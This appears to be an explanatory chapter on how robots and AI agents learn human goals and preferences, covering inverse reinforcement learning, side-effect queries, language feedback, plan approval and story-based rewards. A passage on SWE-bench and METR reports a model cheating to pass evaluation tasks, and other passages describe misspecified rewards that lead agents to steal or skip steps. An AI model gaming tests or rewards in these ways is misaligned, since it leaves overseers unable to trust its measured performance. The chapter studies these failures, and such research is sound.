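In the Tower of Hanoi, the goal is to move a stack of three blocks to a new location. Rosie first guessed that the large block should be on the blue location. It left out the other two blocks because they were already on top of the large one in the same order at the start. Its guess also included some facts that the teacher did not want, such as the location being larger than the block. The teacher told Rosie to ignore "below" and "larger than" and to focus on the blocks, and Rosie then had the right goal.

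The missing blocks show a general problem with inferring goals from change. When a person sets up an example, whatever she wants to keep stays as it was, so a learner that looks for differences discards it. The rug was clean before the robot moved and is clean in the example, so Rosie would probably leave the clean rug out of the goal.

Rosie can also learn a goal from step-by-step instructions, but it may mistake the result of a step for part of the goal. If it has to open the pantry to fetch a block, it treats an open pantry as part of the goal of moving a block. Unless the teacher says "ignore the pantry", Rosie will open the pantry every time it moves a block.

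In all four games that Kirk and colleagues tried, showing the goal took fewer words than describing it. The saving was largest in the Eight Puzzle, where the description took 69 words. The word counts are for a teacher who knows what Rosie can understand and makes no mistakes, and they exclude the effort of moving the blocks. They also partly reflect Rosie's limited English, since it could not process the eight-word description "all blocks are on locations with matching colors". Rosie also could not learn a goal with alternatives or an ongoing job such as patrolling a building, and it could not learn from an example alone that something should *not* be the case.

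### Asking what may change

People rarely list the things that should stay the same, because there are so many of them. A robot could avoid changing anything the task doesn't require it to change, but this can be too cautious. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) mentions a robot that goes out to buy coffee because making it would have an "impact" on the water and the coffee machine.

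An agent can also ask what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it may not, and those nobody has mentioned. The agent treats the unmentioned features as forbidden until it has permission to change them. It then works out which of them it would have to change to follow a better plan, and chooses its questions to minimise the largest regret it could be left with.

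Suppose nobody has mentioned the rug or a vase in the far corner of the kitchen. No good route goes near the vase, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. Ignoring the rug, A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, so the robot may be giving up 2 points for nothing by staying off the rug. It therefore asks whether it may dirty the rug. The respondent says no, so the robot takes B. It doesn't consider D, because it already knows how many points it loses per step.

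This question catches the reward designer's omission, and if the respondent can't be reached, the robot keeps the rug clean. But permission is all or nothing, so it can't convey the size of w. A respondent with a w of 0.5 would prefer the rug clean, other things being equal, and might well say no. The robot would then take B, with a return of 4, although A would have given her 5.

### Reading preferences from the state of the world

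A robot may be able to infer what people want from the state of a room, without asking. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands intact in a busy room, the owner has presumably been walking round it. If a basket of apples sits by an apple tree, somebody wanted apples enough to pick them, so the robot can infer what to do as well as what to avoid.

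Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that a person has been acting in the room for T steps before the robot first sees it. For any candidate reward function θ, the robot can calculate how likely each possible history would have been. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state it sees:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state the robot sees, and the sum covers every trajectory τ of T steps that ends there. The robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. The modelled person can make mistakes, because actions with better long-term prospects are exponentially more likely but never certain.

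A simplified version of the kitchen example shows how much an observer can infer from a clean rug. Suppose the respondent has walked to the sink once, choosing each of the four routes with probability proportional to e raised to the power of that route's return, and that treading on the rug leaves a permanent mark. The chance that she avoided the rug is about 9% if w is 0 and about 68% if w is 2. A clean rug is therefore seven times as likely if she minds treading on it than if she doesn't, and about 50 times as likely after two such walks.

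If shoes leave no mark on the rug, the kitchen looks the same whatever w is, so the robot can't infer w from it. Shah and colleagues use a carpet as their example of something about which the state reveals little. An intact vase in a corner that nobody passes is equally uninformative, because it would have survived anyway. The robot also has to know in advance how the world works so that it can simulate the past. The researchers gave it this knowledge in their experiments, which used small grid worlds.

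The robot has to combine even a correct inference with what the person asks for now. If her room is a mess, the robot will see no sign that she values tidiness, yet she may have bought the robot to tidy up. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot ask her when its inference conflicts with her request. In the experiments, it adds the inferred reward to the specified one, with a weight that the designer chooses.

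*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated robots with too many possible states to list. Neural networks learned which features of a state matter and what probably came before it, so that the program could work backwards step by step. The program could reproduce a particular skill from a single state. However, that state came from a policy that was already optimal for the skill, whereas the state of most kitchens does not result from optimal behaviour.

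### Subgoals that nobody thinks to mention

People also leave things out because they believe those things will happen anyway. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a way to the art museum. She expects to cross the river and see the city centre, but doesn't say so because she thinks every route goes that way. The agent knows about the metro and takes her underground.

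A *bottleneck* is a state that every successful path passes through. The river crossing is a bottleneck in the tourist's model of the city, though not in the agent's. Tulli and colleagues treat the bottlenecks in her model as candidates for unstated subgoals. Since the agent doesn't know exactly what she believes, it considers a set of possible models. To test a state in one of them, it makes the penalty for visiting that state larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If it can still get a positive total reward, some path to the goal avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

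The agent then checks whether one plan can pass through all the candidates. If so, it carries out that plan without asking anything. Otherwise it first asks about the candidates that it can't reach, and then about those that it can't combine, in an order that minimises the expected number of questions. It stops as soon as it has a plan that is certain to satisfy her, or has determined that none exists.

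In 8-by-8 mazes, this took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In a layout of four connected rooms of the same size, both needed 3.2. The calculation took around five minutes, which is slow for such small worlds.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single targeted question. When asked which they would buy, 68.5% chose the second. The preference was clearer for a tour guide, where the thorough robot asked 22 questions, than for an office assistant, where it asked five and the result was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that people dislike being asked 22 questions, but it doesn't show that one question is enough to find out what they want, because the researchers wrote the scenarios and told participants what to expect of the robot.

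The method also assumes that the respondent always recognises an unstated subgoal when the agent names it, and it only looks for states that she expects the agent to visit. If she thinks that a chair blocks the rug, she will expect the robot to go round, so the square beside the rug becomes a candidate subgoal. The robot can include that square in its route without asking, but it may still cross the rug elsewhere.

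### Learning when to ask about the goal

The agents described so far follow fixed rules for choosing questions. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information from Humans*, Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé (2022) trained an agent to learn by trial and error when a question is worth asking. The agent searches simulated houses for objects, following instructions such as "find a mug in a kitchen". Several places may fit the instruction, but only the one the person has in mind counts as correct.

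At each step the agent can move, stop or ask for one of three things: a description of where it is, a fuller description of the goal, or a subgoal about halfway to it. A request carries the same penalty as a move, and stopping in the wrong place carries a penalty equal to the remaining distance to the right one.

| Test | Success without help | Success with learned requests |
|---|---|---|
| Known house, new starting room | 43.4% | 85.8% |
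| Known house, new type of object | 16.4% | 78.2% |
| New house | 3.0% | 19.8% |

The agent learned to ask about the goal at most once, at the beginning, and to ask for subgoals mainly in the middle of a search, when it got stuck. It also asked for many more subgoals in new houses. Another agent made the same average number of each type of request but timed most of them at random, and it succeeded in 12.7% of searches in new houses. The learned timing therefore helped, but the first agent still failed four times out of five, too often to be much use.

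The assistant was a program that had access to the shortest path and always gave truthful answers. What an agent learns to ask the assistant also depends on its penalties. This agent lost points for moving, making requests and ending up in the wrong place, so it had no incentive to find out whether anyone had a preference about something like a rug.

### When a test defines the goal

Language-model agents that write software are given the same kind of goal, usually as a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An agent changes the code, and a program then runs tests on the result. The agent has solved the problem if the tests pass, so the goal state is in effect any version of the code that passes them.

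In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, the 27.6% of the set that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones most likely to be flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

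A test that rejects correct solutions defines the goal too narrowly, as if the kitchen robot failed whenever the cup's handle pointed to the right. A test can also be too loose and accept a result that the agent reached by cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to decide how to treat such results in June 2026, when it estimated the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

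The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust and had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the larger figure in particular should not be taken as a measure of ability. But both estimates come from the same attempts, and differ more than twentyfold because of one decision about which ways of reaching the goal were allowed.

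## Showing or describing trajectories, from 2000

A photograph of the cup in the sink doesn't show which route the robot took, so a respondent who cares about the route can demonstrate it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner looks for a reward function under which her demonstration is good, and can then use that function to plan routes in other kitchens. A robot that only copied her movements would fail if the sink were in a different place.

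### Many reward functions fit

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) start with a policy, assume that it is the best one, and work out all the reward functions that would make it so. The main difficulty is that there are usually a great many such functions. They always include the one that gives zero to everything, because then no policy is better than any other.

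In the kitchen, most of the reward function is already known, but the problem remains. If the respondent steers the robot along route B and makes no errors, B's return of 4 must be at least as high as that of every other route:

- Compared with A, 4 ≥ 6 − 2w, so w is at least 1.
- Compared with C, 4 ≥ 5 − w, so w is at least 1.
- Compared with D, 4 ≥ 1, which is true whatever w is.

The demonstration therefore shows that w is at least 1 and sets no upper limit. The true value of 2 fits, but so does 2,000, at which the robot would drive round the house for an hour to spare one tile. Repeating the demonstration wouldn't narrow the range, because she would take B every time.

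Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. In the kitchen, one way to do this is to maximise the gap between B and the next best route. The gap is w − 1 until w reaches 4, then stays at 3 because D becomes the next best route. The rule therefore picks a w of 4 or more, at least twice the true value, and nothing the respondent did supports that choice.

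The mistake is harmless here, since B is the best route either way. But in a hallway where avoiding one rug tile takes three extra steps, she would prefer the robot to cross the tile, and a robot that had inferred a w of 4 would go around it.

### Matching behaviour without knowing the reward

The learner doesn't always need the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The kitchen's reward has this form, with arrivals, steps and rug tiles as the features. Route B has one arrival, six steps and no tiles, and any policy with the same counts earns the same return whatever the weights are. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, though it may never recover that function.

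This guarantee depends on the designer choosing the right features, because demonstrations don't help with a feature that was left out. A robot that counts arrivals and steps but not rug tiles could match route B by crossing the rug in four steps and wasting two more. Abbeel and Ng had in mind tasks such as driving, where the features are known but the weights are hard to write down.

Matching counts can also produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If the respondent takes A half the time and B the other half, she averages five steps and one tile, the same counts as C, which she never took. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many mixtures of policies can match an imperfect demonstrator's counts, and that the earlier method had no principled way to choose between them.

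### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the counts and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible, which means that it has the highest *entropy*. For the respondent who alternates between A and B, that distribution gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. In general, when the outcomes of actions are certain, the principle leads to the same exponential rule as in the clean-rug example:

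P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z

Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of e^R over all the available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra point of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

| Route | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 33% | 9% | under 1% |
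| B | 9% | 33% | 64% | 91% |
| C | 24% | 33% | 24% | 5% |
| D | under 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The probability of B keeps rising towards 95% as w increases, so a single demonstration of B still sets no upper limit on w. Demonstrations that include mistakes can set one. Suppose that in ten trips the respondent takes B seven times, C twice and A once, for an average of 0.4 tiles per trip. The value of w that best fits these trips is about 2.0. If she cared much more about avoiding the rug, she would have strayed onto it less often.

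That estimate depends on how careful the learner assumes she is. Many models multiply the return in the formula by a *rationality parameter*, β, which is higher for someone who more reliably picks the better option. The calculation above uses a β of 1. With a β of 2, the same ten trips give a w of about 1.5. A careful person who minds a little and a careless one who minds a lot would divide their trips between A, B and C in the same proportions, so the learner can't tell from those trips which she is. The frequency with which she takes D, a pointless detour that has nothing to do with the rug, would help the learner tell, but she may have to make a great many trips before she takes it once.

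Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose cabs recorded over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. The method described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and counted the turns. It trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the route of each of the other 7,403 from its start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for a program that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The method matched at least 90% of the driver's route in 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route program. The next-best method was much closer, at 77.7% and 50.8%.

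These are good predictions of what drivers do, but it is less clear whether they reveal what drivers want. A driver may stick to a familiar road because nobody has told him about a better one. The learner would count his habit as a preference and recommend the road to other people.

### When the respondent can't do it herself

The main objection to asking for demonstrations is that people can recognise good performance in many tasks they cannot do. Even someone who can carry a cup may struggle to move a robot arm with a joystick.

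A model that allows for random mistakes doesn't solve this. Suppose the respondent means to take route B but steers badly and clips one tile every time. Every demonstration then shows route C, so the best-fitting w is about 1, half the true value, and more demonstrations only narrow the estimate around that wrong value.

Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr ask the expert to score trajectories instead of demonstrating them. The trajectories may be far from optimal, and the learner infers the reward function from the scores. The expert no longer needs the skill to perform the task, but also loses the chance to introduce a route nobody else has thought of, which is the main attraction of a demonstration. Other methods keep that advantage and ask the expert for only part of a trajectory.

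She can *correct* the robot while it moves, by pushing its arm or briefly taking over the controls. If the robot sets off along A and she pushes it onto B, she evidently prefers B to A, so w is at least 1. The learner gets as much information from this one push as it did from the full demonstration. But a push is hard to interpret. If she moves the arm away from the stove, she may also lift it and slow it down without intending to, and the learner has to infer which of these changes she wanted. If she doesn't correct the rest of the route, she may approve of it or may not have been watching.

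She can also *sketch* a path on a floor plan, which takes no skill with the controls. A line round the rug shows the route, but not the speed or how tightly to hold the cup, and she may draw it through a gap too narrow for the robot. The learner has to fill in what she left out and find the path closest to her line that the robot can follow.

Finally, she can use words, either to describe the whole trajectory or to comment on one that she has just seen. (For a language model, whose actions are words, a written answer can itself be a demonstration.)

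### Learning from what people say

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people say whatever they liked. They paired 208 participants to play a game. In each pair, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, and sent the learner chat messages after each attempt. Each pair played ten rounds.

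A classifier sorted the messages into three forms. In 63% of rounds, the teacher evaluated what the learner had done, as in "Not a good move". In 34%, the teacher described what was valuable, such as by saying that yellow was bad. The teacher said what the learner should have done in only 6%, as in "Top left would have been better". Teachers tended to describe at first and switch to praise as their learners improved. Sumers and colleagues think such instructions were rare because it is harder to specify the best trajectory in words than to name the features that make it good.

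They also built programs that learn from such messages. The program identifies how positive each message is and which features it concerns. If the kitchen robot takes route C and the respondent says "Not great", the criticism applies to everything about C, including its five steps and its one rug tile. "You should have gone round" applies to the features of the other route, and "I don't like marks on the rug" applies to the rug alone. The program then uses linear regression to find the reward weights that best explain her reactions.

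In a live test, 148 new participants each taught one of three programs. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0 |
| Program with assumptions about conversation | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the first experiment | 44.3 |

The program with the extra assumptions did almost as well as the human learners, although only the humans could see their score after each round. It treated a neutral mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and lowered its estimate of every feature the teacher did not mention. Lowering those estimates was sensible in this game, where teachers wanted the bonus and had only a few shapes and colours to discuss. It could be a serious mistake in a kitchen, where people leave the obvious unsaid.

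The game also made language easier to interpret than usual, because the researchers gave the program lists of synonyms for the colours and shapes. They assigned preferences to the teachers, so the experiment shows that a learner can recover a reward function the teacher already knows, but not that people can put their own half-formed wishes into words.

### Remarks about a robot's movements

A remark such as "move farther from the stove" says which way to change a trajectory but not by how much. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a robot to use such remarks without a list of synonyms. The method has four steps:

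1. The researchers collect pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence that describes the difference, such as "move closer to the cube". The sentence doesn't have to express anybody's preference.
2. Neural networks learn to represent trajectories and sentences as lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a sentence point in the direction of the change it describes.
3. The respondent watches one trajectory and makes a remark. The program adds the numbers for her remark to those for the trajectory, and the result represents an imaginary, improved trajectory.
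4. The reward model learns to rate the imaginary trajectory above the one she saw. It also learns to rate it above the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, on the assumption that she mentioned the change that mattered most to her.

The assumption in the last step gets more information out of each remark, but it won't always hold. She may mention the stove just because the arm passed it last.

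Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person taught it twice, with 20 questions each time, once by commenting on single trajectories and once by choosing the better of two. Commenting took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, presumably because people had only one trajectory to watch. The average survey score was 23.9% higher for comments, and participants gave higher ratings to the behaviour that the robot learned from comments. Nine of the ten considered comments time-efficient, and one said so of comparisons. More people considered comparisons convenient (eight, against six for comments).

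The study had only ten participants, and Yang and colleagues had told them to avoid the pan, so the robot was partly learning the experimenters' preference. The robot also chose from only 32 recorded trajectories and could only handle remarks about objects in its training data. Still, the time saving shows that richer answers need not take longer to give.

Remarks don't fully answer the objection about skill, because somebody has to provide a trajectory to remark on. In simulations, Yang and colleagues also tried improving a trajectory one remark at a time, without learning a reward function. The robot improved but never reached the best trajectory. Each step ignored the earlier remarks, so the robot could cycle between several fairly good trajectories. Learning a reward function from all the remarks together avoids this problem.

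### Approving a written plan

An agent based on a language model can describe a trajectory in place of the user, by writing a numbered plan that the user then edits or approves. The user doesn't need to know how to do the task or think of a plan, but she has to notice what is wrong with the agent's plan.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested how well people do this. They gave 248 participants six everyday tasks, which an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo carried out in a simulation. Half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others had to accept it. Separately, half could supervise the execution. Before each action, these participants could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people. The agent's plans were flawed for the first three tasks below and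 correct for the other three.

| Task | No involvement | Supervised execution only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
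| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages are the shares of attempts that ended with the correct result. The averages do not differ significantly, but user involvement made a clear difference in three of the tasks.

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange. The agent had put two transactions into one step and could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless somebody split the step. Most participants who could edit the plan didn't fix this. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and some participants made it worse by editing it. Supervising the execution helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not meet the request, and some users caught the mistake.

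People were poor at telling good plans from bad ones. Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. Being able to edit did not significantly improve people's judgement on any task, and made it worse on the alarm task. Of the 121 people who had the editing tools, 104 changed at least one plan, so the result wasn't due to people ignoring the tools. He and colleagues suspect that the plans looked convincing. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence.

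GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind the models that agents use in 2026, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about people may hold up better, because a stronger model can make a flawed plan look even more convincing. But the participants checked plans for somebody else's errands against a fixed list of requirements. Someone booking their own holiday might read the plan more carefully, and might change it for reasons the researchers' scoring could not capture.

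A learner should therefore be cautious about treating approval as evidence of a preference. "Pick up the cup, go to the sink, put the cup in it" is a good plan, but it describes all four routes through the kitchen. If the respondent approves it and the robot takes route A, her approval doesn't show that she accepts the rug getting dirty. If she changes the second step to "go round the rug to the sink", the learner has better evidence, because she must have thought about the rug to write that.

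Even a good plan may not lead to the behaviour the user wanted. In 717 attempts, the agent had a plan with the highest quality rating, yet it failed in 235 of them, about a third. It usually got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a valid action. He and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate the whole task first, so that the user can see the result before deciding whether to change anything. Seeing the outcome as well as the plan might make a missing transaction easier to spot, though they did not test this.

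## Predicting what an intelligent agent would do, from 2009

Someone who reads an agent's plan or watches a simulation of it knows roughly what the agent will do. Without either, she has to predict it, and a learner can record her prediction as data. How the learner can use this data depends on which of three questions she answered.

| Question | A possible answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
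| "The robot is at the edge of the rug with the cup. What will it do?" | "Go straight across." | Her beliefs about this robot's goal and abilities |
| "How do people here usually take a cup to the sink?" | "They walk round the rug." | Custom |
| "The robot has just driven over the rug. Does that surprise you?" | "No, it was in a hurry." | Whether she can think of a goal that the behaviour serves |

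All three answers could come from a respondent whose w is 2. A learner that treated the first answer as a wish would send the robot across the rug. If it treated the second as a wish, it would choose the right route, but only because the household's custom happens to match what she wants.

### Working backwards from actions to goals

To predict an agent's next move, a person needs some idea of its goal, and often has to infer that goal from what the agent has done so far. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed a model of how people do this. In *inverse planning*, the observer reasons backwards from the agent's actions to the goal that would have produced them, assuming that the agent pursues its goal more or less efficiently.

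People make this assumption very early. Infants between six and twelve months old expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after an obstacle has moved. By age five, children assume that people plan their actions to gain as much as possible with the least effort, according to research that Liu and Spelke (2016) review.

The model first estimates how likely each goal is:

P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(actions so far | goal) × P(goal)

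The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is high if the actions are an efficient way to reach that goal, and the second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The model then predicts the next action by adding up over all the goals:

P(next action | actions so far) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | actions so far)

Baker and colleagues tested the model with films of a dot moving through a maze. They told participants that the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, letters marked three possible goals. The film stopped partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to goal B. If the alien walked round the wall instead of using the gap, people thought B less likely, but the same path did not count against B when the wall had no gap.

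In the second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they watched an alien walk to its goal and then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and four models.

| Experiment | People | One fixed goal | Goal may change | Possible subgoal | Latest move only |
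|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new path | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The last column is for a simple rule that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards. This rule did almost as well as inverse planning in the first experiment, so the 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The third experiment is stronger evidence. When an alien had made a detour through the same square from several starting places, people expected it to do so again, and they were surer if the detour was long. When a wall explained the bend in its path, they expected it to go straight to the goal next time. Only the model with subgoals predicted both judgements.

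No single model did best in all three experiments, and a critic could say that one can always find some kind of goal that fits. There were also few participants, all from one university's volunteer pool. But they had no stake in where the aliens went, so their answers are an unusually clean measure of what they predicted, separate from what they wanted.

### Why a prediction is not a wish

The respondent in the kitchen does have a stake. Suppose she is 70% sure that the robot only wants to save time, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it minds the rug as much as she does. If it always takes the best route for its goal, it will take A in the first case and B in the second. The probability of A is therefore

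P(A) = 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7

She predicts A with probability 0.7, and she wants B.

The same problem remains if she allows for the robot making some mistakes, although the numbers change. With the exponential rule from the discussion of demonstrations and a β of 1, she would predict A with a probability of 49%, B with 26%, C with 24% and D with 1%. If she then watches the robot take route B once, her probability that it minds the rug rises from 30% to about 75%, and she predicts B for the next trip with a probability of 51% and A with only 23%. Her prediction changed because she learned something about the robot, while her w stayed at 2.

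A learner can infer her belief about the robot's goal from the 0.7, which is useful to a designer who wants to find out where the robot will surprise people. But a neighbour who has the same beliefs about the robot and doesn't care about rugs would also answer 0.7, so the answer doesn't help the learner estimate w.

Calling the agent "intelligent" may make the problem worse. Inverse planning treats intelligence as efficiency, and if the respondent does too, the word will make her more likely to predict the short cut.

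### Labelling what a robot does

The question about surprise has a practical use. A robot that has to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs might be the cheapest plan for a robot that can't easily move around. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, want robots to avoid plans like that. In principle, their robot picks the plan with the lowest value of

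cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan that the person expects

where α sets how much her expectations count. The robot can't look up the plan she expects, so the researchers estimate the distance from labels. A person who knows the robot's goal watches it act and labels each action with the task that it seems to serve, such as "collect" or "store". If she can't think of one, she leaves the label empty and the action counts as inexplicable. The *explicability* of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label. She can also label the task that she expects next, which gives a separate measure of predictability. A program learns to imitate her labels and uses them to score new plans.

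Zhang and colleagues tried this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Heavy blocks took more effort to lift but looked the same as light ones. In one problem, the least-effort plan left the heavy block where it was and piled the light ones on top, while the explicable plan moved the heavy block. Thirteen people labelled videos of both kinds of plan for eight problems. They found a purpose for 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and rated those plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility, compared with 77.8% and 6.92 for the least-effort plans. The researchers had picked problems in which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would presumably be smaller in everyday work.

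These labels depend heavily on what the viewer knows. The plan that took the least effort looked odd to her because she could not see which block was heavy. If somebody had told her, she might well have preferred that plan, and the robot would have had no reason to do the extra lifting.

Behaviour can also make perfect sense to the respondent and still be unwelcome. In a rover simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the person with a fixed rule that labels an action inexplicable if it leaves the rover no closer to finishing the job. By that rule, all four steps of route A are explicable. Route B takes six steps to do the same job, so at least one of them must be inexplicable, and its score is at most 5 out of 6. A robot that maximised explicability would therefore take route A and drive over the rug. The respondent could prevent this by adding "protect the rug" to the list of tasks, but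 then the labels would only reflect a preference she had already stated.

### Turning stories into rewards

People's expectations about how a task normally goes are easier to collect in bulk, because people put them into stories. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl built a program called Scheherazade that turns crowdsourced stories about the same kind of event into a *plot graph*. The graph records which events can happen, which must come before which, and which never occur in the same story. A single graph can include two quite different accounts of a trip to the pharmacy.

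Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, used such plots to train agents. Their system, Quixote, works as follows:

1. It groups sentences with similar meanings into events and throws away sentences that fit no group.
2. It learns the possible orders of events and produces a cleaned-up set of plots.
3. It compares the wording of each event with the names of the actions available to the agent, and drops events that match none of them.
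4. It arranges the plots in a tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is one complete plot.
5. It rewards the agent for any action that takes it one event further along the tree.

The tree keeps track of the agent's place in the story. Without it, an agent rewarded for entering the bank could keep walking in and out to collect the reward again. The agent chooses its own actions between events, so nobody has to describe every step.

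A companion paper, *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016), tests the last part of this process. The agent has to fetch medicine, and if the only reward is for bringing home the strong drugs, the quickest policy is to steal them. Harrison and Riedl drew a plot graph, allowing 213 stories, in which the customer gets a prescription, withdraws money and pays. Each event earned a reward of 10 times the share of stories that included it, and every other state carried a penalty of 1. After 200,000 practice runs, the agent behaved like an honest customer, and if neither the clinic nor the doctor gave it a prescription, it bought the weak drugs instead. This shows that a plot can produce a workable reward function, but it does not test learning from people, because the researchers wrote the plot.

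The stories used in *Learning From Stories* came from crowdworkers and described a bank robbery. Before using them, Harrison and Riedl tried two simple rewards. When they rewarded the characters for reaching any ending, the police turned up immediately and arrested the robber before he had taken anything. When they rewarded the robber's escape with the money, he emptied the till and left without dealing with the teller. Neither result matched the stories, in which the robber always has some contact with the teller or the police.

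How much behaviour counts as normal also depends on how closely an event's wording must match the name of an action. Three plots remained at a matching threshold of 0.8, 52 at 0.7, and 2,936 at 0.6.

The crowdworkers who described a bank robbery presumably didn't want anyone to rob a bank, and were writing down how a robbery usually goes in films. At the pharmacy, custom and preference agree, since most people both expect customers to pay and want them to. A learner that has only the stories can't distinguish the ones that describe what people want from the ones that only describe what usually happens.

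Harrison and Riedl point out that stories also leave out what their writers think is too obvious to mention. Few people who wrote about taking a cup to the sink would mention the rug. Quixote would reward the agent for picking up the cup and for putting it in the sink, and leave it to find the most efficient route between those two steps, which is route A.

### The expectations behind a reward function

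A reward function can also be evidence of what its author expected the agent to do. The author has some behaviour in mind, imagines how the agent would respond to various rewards, and chooses one that seems to produce that behaviour. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) proposes that the agent should infer these expectations instead of simply maximising the reward.

An expectation here is a limit on how often the agent visits a set of states. "Never drive on the rug" sets the frequency to zero, and "get to the sink" requires it to be more than zero. A reward function is *misspecified* if it meets all its author's expectations in the world as she believes it to be, but some policy that is optimal in the real world violates one of them.

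Suppose an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the supervisor has mixed up which is which. Any reward function that looks right to her will make the agent press the wrong switch. A learner therefore has no "true" reward function to recover, because none works both in her model of the world and in the real world. But her expectation that the agent will end up safe applies equally well to both worlds.

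The agent starts with the human's reward function and her model of the world, and works out which policies she would have considered optimal. She may have wanted the agent to avoid any state that none of these policies visit, and to reach any state that all of them visit. The agent then looks for a policy that meets all these possible expectations in the real world. If there isn't one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this?"

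Suppose the respondent in the kitchen example writes a reward function with 10 points for arriving and −1 for each step, because she believes chairs are blocking the whole rug. B is the best route in her model, but somebody has moved the chairs, so a robot that maximised her reward would take A. A robot that reconstructs her expectations would find that no optimal route in her model touches the rug, so it would treat the rug as possibly forbidden and take B.

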